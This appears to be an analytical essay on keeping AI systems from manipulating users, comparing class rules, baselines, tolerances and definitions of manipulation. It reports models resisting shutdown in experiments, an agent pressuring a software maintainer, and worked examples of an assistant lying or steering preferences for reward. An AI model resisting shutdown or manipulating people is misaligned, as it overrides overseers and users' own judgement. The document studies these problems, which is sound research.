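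The designer can't work out how to do better from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to go and exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energised she is in favour of it and would want the AI to nudge her the next time she is tired. In the model, her states, actions and scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a class rule that refers only to the parts of the model has to treat the two alike. To separate them, the designer has to add something about the kind of change each person goes through.

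### What a cognitive state contains

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy of doing nothing, and use their model to compare eight objectives for an AI. For class rules, what goes into θ matters more. They informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer if developers applied it to that person now. Such methods work from people's choices and ratings, and they mistake many other things for preferences. They may infer that people like clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. If a woman who has just eaten breakfast turns down another, they may infer that she no longer likes breakfast.

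Changes in beliefs, moods, biases or hunger can therefore show up as changes in θ. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to say that a person's reward function has changed when only her beliefs have. They also doubt that anyone can completely separate these factors. Developers could try to correct people's feedback for bias, but earlier work they cite shows that learning people's biases is impossible in general. Developers could also try to put people in a state where they give unbiased answers, but the philosopher Roderick Firth thought such an ideal observer would have to be omniscient.

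A class rule based on θ has all these problems. It would put two trajectories in different classes even if they differed only in whether the user has lunch at noon or at one. Measurement is also difficult, because asking people what they want can shape the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the well-known finding that people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. An AI that asks questions to find out which class it is in may move the person into another class by asking.

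### Counting only basic preferences

A narrower rule would count only changes in what people basically want. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe how standard economic theory draws this line. Basic preferences, which they call fundamental, rank fully specified outcomes. Derived preferences rank actions, based on what the person thinks each action will lead to. The user on warfarin has a basic preference for being free of pain without internal bleeding over being free of pain with it. His preference for ordering ibuprofen derives from that basic preference and his ignorance about the drug. The assistant's warning changes only the derived preference.

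Kanwal and Tran provide the notation for such a rule. They build on the model of Carroll and colleagues but separate beliefs, b, from preferences, θ, in the cognitive state. A designer could sort trajectories by the course of θ and ignore b. The table compares this rule with the schedule rule and a rule based on the whole cognitive state. "Ranked" means the AI can prefer one course to the other.

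| Case | What most designers would want | Classes by instructions | Classes by whole cognitive state | Classes by basic preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning stops the ibuprofen order | Ranked | Unranked | Unranked | Ranked |
| An argument leads the trainee lawyer to teaching | Unclear | Unranked | Unranked | Depends on whether it changed her values or her view of the two jobs |
| Lessons make the pupil enjoy mathematics | Ranked | Ranked | Unranked | Unranked, if enjoyment is basic |
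| Praise leads the novelist to accept weaker chapters | Unranked | Ranked | Unranked | Unranked if her standards fell, ranked if she misjudges the chapters |
| The assistant leaves out the noise in one flat | Unranked | Unranked, if he then asks it to secure that flat | Unranked | Ranked |
| Prompt answers make the user impatient | Ranked | Ranked | Unranked | Unranked, if patience is basic |

The schedule rule does worst on warnings, unless the designer rewards them under the instruction already in force. That remedy is weaker if the classes depend on the whole cognitive state. The designer can still reward the act of warning, but rewarding the user's understanding has no effect, because he understands in either every outcome in a class or none of them. The AI would have no reason to prefer a warning that he reads to one in small print. A rule based on the whole cognitive state covers every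 form of manipulation in the table only because it covers everything that anyone could learn.

The rule based on basic preferences handles the warning well but permits deception. Suppose the assistant with the manuscript falsely tells the user that his publisher no longer checks citations. The user still wants an accurate book without needless work, but he now asks for formatting. His basic preferences take the same course whether or not the assistant lies, so all the trajectories fall in one class, and classwise dominance amounts to comparing expected rewards. If the lie works as well as the persuasion in the earlier example and reduces reward by as much, the expected reward is 7.8 with the lie and 5.2 without it, so the AI lies. Most lies raise the same problem because they change what the victim thinks will serve his goals and leave the goals alone.

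A designer might add beliefs back to the class rule, so that trajectories fall in different classes when the user believes different things about his publisher. The AI then has no motive to tell the lie, but it also has no motive to correct the user if he already believes the same falsehood. A class rule can keep an AI from comparing two trajectories, but it can't make the AI favour the one in which the user is right. To do that, the designer has to keep both trajectories in one class and change the ranking within it.

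One way to do this, which Carroll and colleagues mention, is to score each step as the person would if his beliefs were correct. An author who knew the publisher's real policy might value the formatting at 2 instead of 10. The lie would then score 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and saying nothing would score 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, so the lie would no longer score higher. The method also works for the flats if the designer's list of correct beliefs includes the noise. It doesn't help with the trainee lawyer, because no fact about law firms settles how much she should care about her working day. Carroll and colleagues concede that separating beliefs from preferences still requires a normative stance.

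### The line between basic and derived can move

Standard economic theory treats basic preferences as fixed, so that every change of mind comes from new information. Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, objected that experience and psychological changes can alter preferences too. Their later paper explains how. A person's preferences depend on properties of the options, but at any time only some properties are salient, meaning that they actually move her. Write M for the set of salient properties. She likes x at least as much as y when

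{P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P},

where ≥ is her ranking of combinations of properties. This ranking stays the same while M varies with the situation.

In a version of the two flats example where the assistant leaves nothing out, one flat is quiet but damp, the other is dry but noisy, and the user ranks quiet above dry. He picks the quiet flat when both properties are salient. If the assistant mentions the noise once and then spends three paragraphs on mould, dryness may be the only salient property when he decides, and he would then pick the noisy flat. He believes nothing false, and he could still say which flat is noisy if asked.

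Whether his basic preferences have changed depends on the description. On one description, his preference between the flats is basic, and it changed. On the other, he has stable preferences between flats as he perceives them, and the assistant changed only his perception. Dietrich and List show that the same formula fits both descriptions. They regard the choice between them as partly "in the eye of the beholder", and suggest that psychology may have to settle it. A designer who adopts the first description removes the AI's incentive to include the paragraphs on mould, but one who adopts the second does not.

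The designer also can't avoid the choice by treating every such change as learning. Dietrich and List give the example of a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine would tempt him once he was inside. He expects his preferences to change there, but he doesn't expect to learn anything about wine. Learning is also a poor explanation for why people switch back and forth between preferences as their surroundings change, because it normally only narrows down what a person thinks is possible.

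It is also unclear how deep a preference must be to count as basic. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. If only values are basic, the enthusiastic pupil and the impatient user both move into the ranked region, where most designers would want them. But an AI could then gain by making the user crave its company, as long as it didn't change the user's values.

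### Users, third parties and the public

An assistant that sends emails and negotiates also changes people who never asked it for anything. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had pressured someone who maintains open-source software.

The schedule rule protects third parties only when influencing them changes the user's instructions. If the assistant gets the user's colleague to talk the user out of the citation check, the user's instructions change and the trajectories fall in different classes. But if a user asks the assistant to get his rent reduced and it bullies the landlord into agreeing, the user's instruction stays the same, so the assistant can rank that trajectory above the one in which the rent isn't reduced.

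Extending the class rule to the landlord's cognitive state would remove this motive, but it would also remove most of the AI's reason to do its job, because the rent comes down only if the landlord changes his mind, and the AI would have no preference for trajectories in which he does. If the rule counted only his basic preferences, the AI could prefer trajectories in which he accepts a fair argument, but it could equally prefer ones in which he believes a lie about rents next door.

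The designer mostly wants to remove the AI's motive to influence the user, and then restore some of it. But users often ask the AI to influence third parties, so widening the unranked region seems like the wrong approach there. It seems better to prohibit lies and threats, or to penalize them within each class.

A class rule that counts one yes-or-no belief per person also creates too many classes. An email to thirty people would give more than a billion, and one option is unlikely to be at least as good as another in all of them. The AI would therefore have few reliable preferences left.

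Some effects appear only across a whole population. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, although nobody tried to persuade them of anything. They also cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made it less diverse overall.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could represent a group by using its aggregated preferences in place of one person's. This would reduce the number of classes but could hide polarisation. If half a population moves from 50% support for a policy to 90%, and the other half moves to 10%, the average stays at 50%, so the AI could still prefer the divided population to the undivided one. A rule based on individuals could instead fail to capture a decline in the variety of the creative work, because each writer's instructions and tastes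 may stay the same.

### Requests as evidence

Any rule that puts different instructions in different classes gives the AI no preference about which instruction people give. But a request is also evidence about what is good. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who picks something up on a walk and would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it once he is told to. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down should also change what an AI prefers, because it is a credible sign that carrying on could be catastrophic, and many agents that took it seriously would then want to shut down. He adds that an AI that cares about human preferences would not be indifferent between evading such a request and honouring it.

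Thorstad directs this argument at a theorem of Thornley's about when agents will interfere with a shutdown button. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tried to interfere. But the argument also counts against deliberately making an AI neutral. A user who tells his assistant to stop checking citations probably has a reason, and an assistant that cared about him would want the new instruction to stand.

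The best reply begins with the fact that classwise dominance compares options within each schedule, so the AI can still use a request as evidence about how to act in the schedules that contain it. It can also prefer not to evade shutdown. Thorstad compares two histories that begin with the same request and differ only in that the AI tries to prevent the shutdown in one and helps it along in the other. Because they are otherwise identical, they are equally long, so Thornley's rule puts them in the same class and lets the AI prefer the one in which it helps. The gap only stops the AI from using the request as evidence for favouring one shutdown time or one schedule of instructions over another.

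That use is worth preventing because the evidence can also favour evasion. Suppose an AI estimates that ignoring a request to stop would gain 10 if the user is mistaken and lose 100 if he is right. It expects to do better by ignoring him whenever it thinks the probability that he is right is below 1/11. An AI that complies only because requests are evidence will stop complying once it is confident enough that the user is mistaken, and a badly trained AI may be confident and wrong.

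Steering also makes users' requests worse evidence of what is right for them. Suppose half the users of the citation service would be better off with formatting, and that without steering, 60% of them and 10% of the others ask to switch. A request then raises the probability that switching is right for that user from 50% to about 86%. If the assistant talks 90% of both groups into asking, a request leaves that probability at 50%, and a developer who reads the log learns nothing from it. To the extent that the gap prevents steering, it keeps requests informative.

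How well this reply works depends on how reliably the AI cares about people. Thorstad grants that his objection would be weaker if agents badly misunderstood human preferences or mostly didn't care about them, but says someone would have to state and defend that assumption.

The experiments he reviews partly support each side. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to carry out the shutdown. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and none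 of the tests involved serious harm. The results suggest that clear requests strongly affect what such models do, as Thorstad would expect, but that the effect varies between models and depends on the wording.

Thorstad is right that neutrality has a downside, but the downside seems acceptable where the AI is persuasive and has only its own estimate of what the user wants. Neutrality is harder to justify when the user emphatically asks the AI to stop, because that is much stronger evidence than an ordinary change of task. A designer can reduce the downside by rewarding the AI equally, under every schedule, for complying with requests people have already made, while leaving unranked what it might lead them to ask for next.

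## How can ordinary side effects be kept out of the unranked region?

Almost anything an AI does will slightly change whichever parts of a person its designer decides to protect. Kanwal and Tran review research in which choosing an option made people value it more and the rejected option less. An assistant may therefore change a writer's taste by asking her which of two versions of a sentence she likes. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites evidence that a language model can shift people's preferences in a short exchange even when its prompt tells it to stay neutral.

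If every change in a person's state of mind puts two trajectories in different classes, the unranked region includes nearly everything. Suppose a user asks when the last train leaves. The right time, the wrong time and a poem about trains would each leave him in a different state of mind, so they belong to three different classes. The AI could still prefer to use less electricity to produce the same words, but it couldn't prefer giving the right time to giving the wrong one.

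When outcomes are uncertain, the AI can become consistently careless as well as arbitrary. Suppose a list of citations contains an error. A careful check finds it with probability 0.9 and a quick check with probability 0.3. The work is worth 8 if the user learns of the error and 5 if he doesn't, but the extra time for a careful check lowers either value by 1. Learning of the error changes the user's beliefs, so the two outcomes fall in different classes.

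| Option | Probability that he learns of the error | Payoff if he learns | Payoff if he doesn't | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check | 0.9 | 7 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Quick check | 0.3 | 8 | 5 | 5.9 |

An AI that maximises expected reward checks carefully, but one that follows classwise dominance never does, because the quick check yields more reward in both classes. Careful checking helps only by making the user more likely to learn something, and classwise dominance doesn't depend on how likely each class is.

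### Measuring change from a baseline

A natural remedy is to count only changes from the baseline, which leaves out those that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues make this precise by assuming that the AI has an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. Write ξ^θ = (θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}) for the course of a person's cognitive state over H steps. They then give three definitions:

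- The natural reward evolution is P(ξ^θ | π_noop), the probability distribution over these courses if the AI does nothing.
- A policy π influences the person if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).
- An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

These definitions count accidental side effects as well as deliberate steering. They don't count a user losing interest in his manuscript after having a child, if he would have lost interest without the AI.

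However, a baseline alone doesn't bring side effects back into the ranked region. Suppose a user's patience would fall by 2 points over a year without the AI, by 3 if the AI answered slowly and by 5 if it answered promptly. Measured from the baseline, the AI's effects are 1 and 3, which still differ by 2. Subtracting the same baseline from every trajectory leaves the differences between them unchanged. A baseline can only bring together trajectories that differ because of events outside the AI's control. To let the AI prefer prompt answers, the designer also has to say which departures from the baseline matter.

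### Requiring an exact match

The strictest answer is that every departure matters. One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare lets the AI maximise the sum of the person's scores at each step, but only among policies for which

P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

This prohibits all influence and doesn't require any preferential gaps. In most of the examples, it left inaction as the only optimal policy. The AI doesn't show Bob conspiracy theories, but it doesn't nudge Diana to exercise either. It also does nothing for Derek, who longs to be a poet but isn't trying to become one. If the AI motivated him, he would be miserable in the life he had wanted.

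Carroll and colleagues judged these results desirable, or roughly so, in all five of their examples. But the examples give the AI only two or three actions, and every action except inaction or its stand-in changes the person, so the constraint was bound to favour inaction. The result would have been different in an example with a useful action that changed nobody. The stronger objection to exact matching is that such actions are rare, as the train example suggests. Exact matching also rules out helping people develop better than they would have alone, which is the purpose of a tutor.

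A looser objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI, and lets the AI influence him. It gives a bad result for Derek. Without the AI he would have kept his ambition, so the AI satisfies it by making him a poet, and he then scores his new life at −10 per step.

Exact matching also has a loophole, because it constrains only how often each course of preferences occurs. Suppose that without the AI, the user with the manuscript would switch to formatting with probability 0.2, whether or not the cited books are available. Suppose also that the books are unavailable with probability 0.2. The AI could talk him into formatting exactly when the books are unavailable and keep him on citations the rest of the time. He would still switch with probability 0.2, so by the definition the AI hasn't influenced him. If a citation check is worth 4 with the books and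 1 without them, and formatting is worth 10, steering him yields 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. Leaving him alone yields 0.8 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.2 × 10 = 4.72, so the AI does better by its objective if it steers him. A designer could close this loophole by requiring a match both when the books are available and when they aren't, but would need to do the same for every other fact that the AI might exploit.

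### What counts as doing nothing?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and say that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hardest to define. In one of their examples, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. They treat serving news as inaction because a feed based on upvotes would show news by default, but they call their choice somewhat arbitrary.

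The problem is worse when someone relies on an assistant every hour, because its silence also affects her. She might miss a meeting, worry about what else it has dropped and stop trusting it. The designer could instead ask what she would be like if she had never had the assistant, but nobody can observe that. *Social Physics* (2026) similarly notes that recommenders and generative assistants intervene in people's lives at scale, often with no untreated group for comparison.

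Researchers can sometimes create such a group by taking a system away from people. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. They consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Measured from this baseline, ordinary use of Facebook has a substantial political influence, partly through the news people read there. Other social media studies compare a recommender's feed with a reverse-chronological feed, another recommender's feed or random recommendations. Each comparison gives a different measure of the same feed's influence.

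The choice of baseline can reverse which action counts as influence. If the user on warfarin would otherwise have ordered ibuprofen online without a warning, the assistant influences him by warning him. The assistant instead influences him by keeping quiet if he would otherwise have bought it from a pharmacist who mentioned the danger. Most designers would prefer the second baseline, but only because they already think he should hear the warning.

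*DeliberationBench* (2026) openly chooses a baseline that the researchers consider legitimate, the deliberative opinion poll, in which members of the public discuss an issue before giving their opinions. People discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading language models, and the changes in their views were positively correlated with the changes in the polls. This method is appealing because people can accept it without agreeing on which way views should move, as long as they agree that the polls are a fair process. The correlation shows that views tended to move in similar ways, but not that the models moved them equally far. The baseline is also unavailable for personal choices, such as which flat a user should rent, because nobody holds deliberative polls on them.

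### Why a tolerance doesn't work

Instead of choosing a better baseline, a designer might ignore small differences. Suppose the AI ranks two trajectories if the user's preferences end up no more than 1 point apart on some scale, and has a preferential gap between them otherwise. Consider three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Shift in the user's preferences | Value of the task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
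| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 1.2 | 3 |

A and B are 0.6 apart, so the AI ranks them and prefers B to A. B and C are also 0.6 apart, so it prefers C to B. If its preferences are transitive, it must then prefer C to A. But A and C are 1.2 apart, so the rule requires the AI to leave them unranked, which means no transitive preferences can satisfy the rule.

A longer chain can connect trajectories that are much further apart. Twenty steps of 0.6 add up to a shift of 12, and the AI prefers the far end to the near end as long as the value rises at every step. If B were worth 5 instead of 2, the AI would prefer B to both A and C, and could leave A and C unranked. This gives little protection, because the AI can usually do the same work slightly worse, and a poorer version of B worth 2 would link A to C again.

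Giving up transitivity doesn't help either. Suppose the AI can choose any of the three trajectories, and never takes one when it prefers another available one. It rejects A because it prefers B, and rejects B because it prefers C, so it always chooses C. If only A and C were available, it would sometimes choose each. Adding B, a milder option than C, has therefore made the AI certain to cause the largest shift.

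Fixed classes avoid the contradiction. If one class covers shifts from 0 up to 1 and another covers shifts from 1 up to 2, then A and B share a class and C is in the next one. The AI prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. This works because sharing a class is transitive, while being within 1 point of each other is not. If A shares a class with B, and B shares a class with another trajectory, then A shares a class with that trajectory too.

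The drawback is that the boundaries are arbitrary. The AI can compare shifts of 0 and 0.99 but not shifts of 0.99 and 1.01. It still has an incentive to shift the user by up to 0.99 when that improves its task performance. If the designer measures each session from a new baseline, ten sessions could shift the user by almost 10 points in total while each session's shift stays in the first class.

Fixed classes also let many side effects back into the unranked region if the designer tracks many attitudes. Suppose the designer tracks 100 attitudes, and an ordinary conversation moves each by one-hundredth of the width of a class. If people's starting points are spread evenly and independently, each attitude has a 1% chance of crossing a boundary. The chance that none crosses is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so almost two conversations in three would put the user in a different class. Wider classes would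 make crossings less frequent but would also leave larger shifts in the ranked region.

Kanwal and Tran use tolerances as limits on policies, which avoids the problem with transitivity. One of their constraints concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals and values. If D_coh measures that conflict at each step and γ discounts later steps, a policy is admissible only if

Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε.

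Kanwal and Tran would also limit how far an AI can shift someone's preferences or beliefs. They accept that AI systems will influence people and regard preventing it altogether as implausible. A limit compares each policy with a fixed number instead of with other policies, so small steps can't add up to a forbidden comparison. With a limit of 1 on the total shift, the AI could choose A or B but not C. It would choose B, because it still has a motive to use all the influence the limit allows. For a designer who wants to remove that motive, a limit can supplement the gaps in the AI's ranking but not replace them.

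### Measured shifts in preferences

Class boundaries and limits both require measuring how far someone's preferences have moved. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which studied systems that choose the posts, videos or products people see. They proposed specifying "safe shifts", which are preference changes that designers trust, and penalising a recommender when it causes users' preferences to depart from them. In one safe shift, users keep their initial preferences. In the other, their preferences change as they would under random recommendations, which were meant to approximate having no recommender.

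Their model represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and an item as another list, x_t. The product x_t · u_t gives the item's value to the user. The distance between the shift that a recommender causes and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe],

which is how much more the user values the chosen items than he would have valued them with the safe preferences.

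They tested this on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a model from economics. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users towards them. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, scored under three sets of preferences. The short-sighted recommender maximised immediate engagement, and the other two used reinforcement learning to maximise a long-term total.

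| Recommender | Users' current preferences | Their initial preferences | Their preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The distance from the random-recommendation baseline (the first column minus the last) was 8.58 for the long-term recommender without a penalty and 0.71 with one. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%.

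The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users. A company couldn't safely do this with real people, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict preference changes from past recommendations and choices alone. A penalised recommender trained on this model still stayed much closer to the safe shifts than an unpenalised one. But the researchers judged the recommenders by the same measures they had trained them to optimise. The results therefore show that designers can reduce the distance from the safe shifts, but not that users would be better off. The researchers also built the simulation to reward manipulation, and they warn that the results may not carry over to real users.

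The measure can be negative even when preferences have changed, which matters for class rules. For the penalised recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, because users valued the chosen items less than they would have at the start. The measure mostly picks up changes that make people more satisfied with what the system gives them. It would rightly count the novelist who comes to accept weaker chapters, and it would leave out a taste unrelated to the AI's work. But it would also count the user who grows used to prompt answers, since her impatience makes her value them more.

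Random recommendations are also a doubtful substitute for having no recommender. The simulated users' preferences drifted under random recommendations too, but in the opposite direction from where the unpenalised recommenders pushed them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) cites evidence that online shoppers typically follow even random recommendations.

That paper and *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) model users who sometimes ignore recommendations so that their innate preferences don't shift much. These users consume less content, but the first paper identifies conditions in which they still do better than users who passively follow recommendations. In effect, the users enforce the baseline themselves. This assumes that they have innate preferences to protect, but Kanwal and Tran argue that people form many of their preferences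 through interaction.

For language models, researchers can run experiments with real people. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, participants discussed dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. A control group saw the same interface but read one fixed AI-written response and couldn't reply. The study reports that conversation temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Because the control group also read AI-written text, the comparison isolates the effect of the exchange and treats any effect of reading such text as part of the baseline. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends recording the direction and size of a change in belief as well as whether the user accepted the AI's answer. A rule with fixed classes would need the same information.

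*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searches transcripts of real conversations for changes in the user, so it needs no baseline for what the user would have been like without the AI. Its classification instructions say that people naturally refine their values through reflection and dialogue. A shift counts as a distortion only if the user doesn't endorse it or it conflicts with the user's "authentic values", so somebody must still decide which values are authentic.

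### How much people change without an AI

Any tolerance also has to allow for how much people's answers vary when no AI is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as number of child dependents, years of life gained from a transplant and past violent crimes. The researchers invited participants to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covered 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

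On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time. They were more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were evenly split. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew, so some people seem to have changed both their individual answers and how they decided.

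This much variation would make a class rule based on such answers unreliable. Suppose a developer sorts people by their answers to ten questions, and someone whose views never change departs from her usual answer to each question 10% of the time. If she answers the questions twice, her two answers to any one question match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the questions are independent, all ten answers match with probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%, so the developer would place her in a different class the second time with probability of about 86%. At the two ends of the range that Keswani and colleagues found, the chance that all ten answers match is about 30% and 2%.

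Random variation mainly harms training and monitoring. It matters less to the choices of an AI that already has the right gaps. If a user's mood varies for reasons unrelated to the AI, and careful work is better than careless work in every mood, careful work still dominates. But during training, the DReST method lowers the reward for repeating a class, so the developer has to recognise repeats. If noise makes almost every run look like a new class, the AI rarely loses reward for steering its user the same way each time, and training does little to create a gap.

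A developer could widen the classes until they covered the natural variation, but steering of the same size would then also fall within a class, though it would be easier to detect across a population. Suppose an AI raises the share of people who choose a particular patient from 50% to 55%. In one person, this would look like ordinary inconsistency. The difference between two groups of 10,000 people, only one of which used the AI, would be about seven standard errors. An auditor could detect the steering without being able to tell which people the AI had changed.

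However, natural variation isn't all noise. Nearly half the participants in the kidney study gave relatively steady answers to the repeated comparisons, and these people tended to rely on fewer features over time. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired or worked out what mattered to them. A designer would want an AI to respect the second kind of change but not the first, and a baseline of natural change includes both. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices alone which had happened, so they recommend also asking people for the reasons behind their decisions.

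## Can legitimate persuasion be told from manipulation by how it works?

Baselines and tolerances measure how far a person's preferences have shifted. A designer could instead look at how the AI shifted them. The trainee lawyer might choose teaching because the assistant gave her a sound argument, or because it played on her fear of failing at a law firm. Her choice is the same either way, but only playing on her fear looks like manipulation.

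Most philosophers who define manipulation try to distinguish it from legitimate persuasion by how it influences people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, reviews their attempts. It begins with ten tactics that one person might use to change another's mind, such as exaggerating the advantages of one option, making the other person feel guilty, nagging them and heightening a fear. A good definition should cover most of these tactics and exclude honest argument.

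### What manipulation does to a person

Perhaps the most familiar idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, the definition is too narrow. It covers none of Irving's ten tactics, because Tonya still deliberates. A looser version that counts every non-rational influence is too broad, because it includes graphic pictures of what smoking does and dressing up for a job interview. A defender can reply that emotions are part of reason, so an alarming picture can give a smoker a good reason to stop. But the defender then has to say which emotional appeals are legitimate, which is nearly the original question. The philosopher Massimo Renzo denies that manipulation bypasses reason. He thinks the manipulator uses a person's reasoning while interfering with her efforts to respond to the reasons she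 has. This seems closer to how flattery and slanted advice work, but it leaves open which reasons count.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Its companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulation targets weaknesses in how people make decisions. Guilt trips and nagging are the main counterexamples, because the victim almost certainly notices them. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides his intentions rather than the influence, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging or the reason for it.

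Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, defend the covertness criterion differently. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. That would make nagging coercion. But they also cite a definition under which coercion leaves a person only one acceptable choice, and the teenager's parents can still say no.

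Trickery accounts of manipulation extend the idea of deception. In a version Noggle proposed in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. This explains why Iago counts as manipulating Othello, but it doesn't easily fit the parents who buy the phone for some peace, since they needn't be wrong about anything. Noggle recently replied that pressure also works through a mistake, because people who give in act against their better judgement. Sometimes they do, but the parents may correctly judge that a quiet evening is worth the money. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls trickery the most influential account but rejects it too.

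Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a patient might take a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. This account covers the nagging teenager but not Iago, and most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow's definition counts both deception and playing on a person's weakness as manipulation. It covers far more cases, but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

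Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation can't be defined by a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. If he is right, designers who need a boundary will have to choose one themselves, much as they did with fixed classes for the size of a shift.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues wanted a characterisation that would fit AI systems. They describe four features that a definition might use:

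- an incentive, which exists if influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training;
- intent, which a system has if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective;
- covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them;
- harm to the person.

A definition based on incentives would include a system that might never act on them, and would miss an untrained system that could manipulate someone by chance. Intent is difficult to measure, but a definition without it would include a system that stumbled on a covert, harmful action once while exploring. A definition based on harm requires deciding which changes in people are harmful, which Carroll and colleagues expect to be politically contentious. It would also leave out manipulation for a person's own good. If the assistant invented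 a story about a dead patient to frighten the warfarin user into cancelling his order, he would be better off, so the definition would not count this as manipulation.

A definition of manipulation that drops harm and counts all intentional influence would also cover useful teaching systems. A system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises is supposed to change what pupils believe, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it would be useless if it didn't pursue its incentive to do so.

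### From definitions to class rules

A designer can build a class rule from any of these accounts. The designer marks every change in a person caused by manipulation, as the account defines it, and puts two trajectories in the same class if they contain the same marked changes at the same times. All trajectories without marked changes share one class, so the AI can rank honest argument, side effects and silence against one another. The table applies four such rules to the six cases. The rule in the last column marks changes that the AI causes as a means to its reward, a condition defined precisely in the formal work on intention below.

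| Case | What most designers would want | Any non-rational influence | Hidden influence | Trickery | Change used as a means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning stops the ibuprofen order | Ranked | Ranked | Ranked | Ranked | Unranked, if the AI earns reward for his understanding |
| An argument leads the trainee lawyer to teaching | Unclear | Ranked | Ranked | Ranked | Unranked, if the AI gains from her choice |
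| Lessons make the pupil enjoy mathematics | Ranked | Unranked | Unranked, if he doesn't notice | Ranked | Unranked, if enjoyment raises his marks |
| Praise leads the novelist to accept weaker chapters | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked, if she doesn't notice | Unranked | Unranked, if the AI's reward depends on her satisfaction |
| The assistant leaves out the noise in one flat | Unranked | Ranked | Unranked | Unranked | Ranked, if the omission only saved words |
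| Prompt answers make the user impatient | Ranked | Unranked | Unranked, if she doesn't notice | Ranked | Ranked |

A rule based on pressure would leave all six cases ranked, because none of them involves nagging or threats.

Each rule requires the AI to know different things. To apply the rule about non-rational influence, it must know whether a person's reasoning produced the change. The rule about hidden influence requires it to know what the person noticed and what they could easily have noticed. The rule about trickery requires it to know which beliefs are true, what deserves attention and which emotions suit the situation. The trickery rule gives the result most designers want in every case where the table lists such a result, but it also requires the most knowledge, and much of that knowledge is moral or practical judgement.

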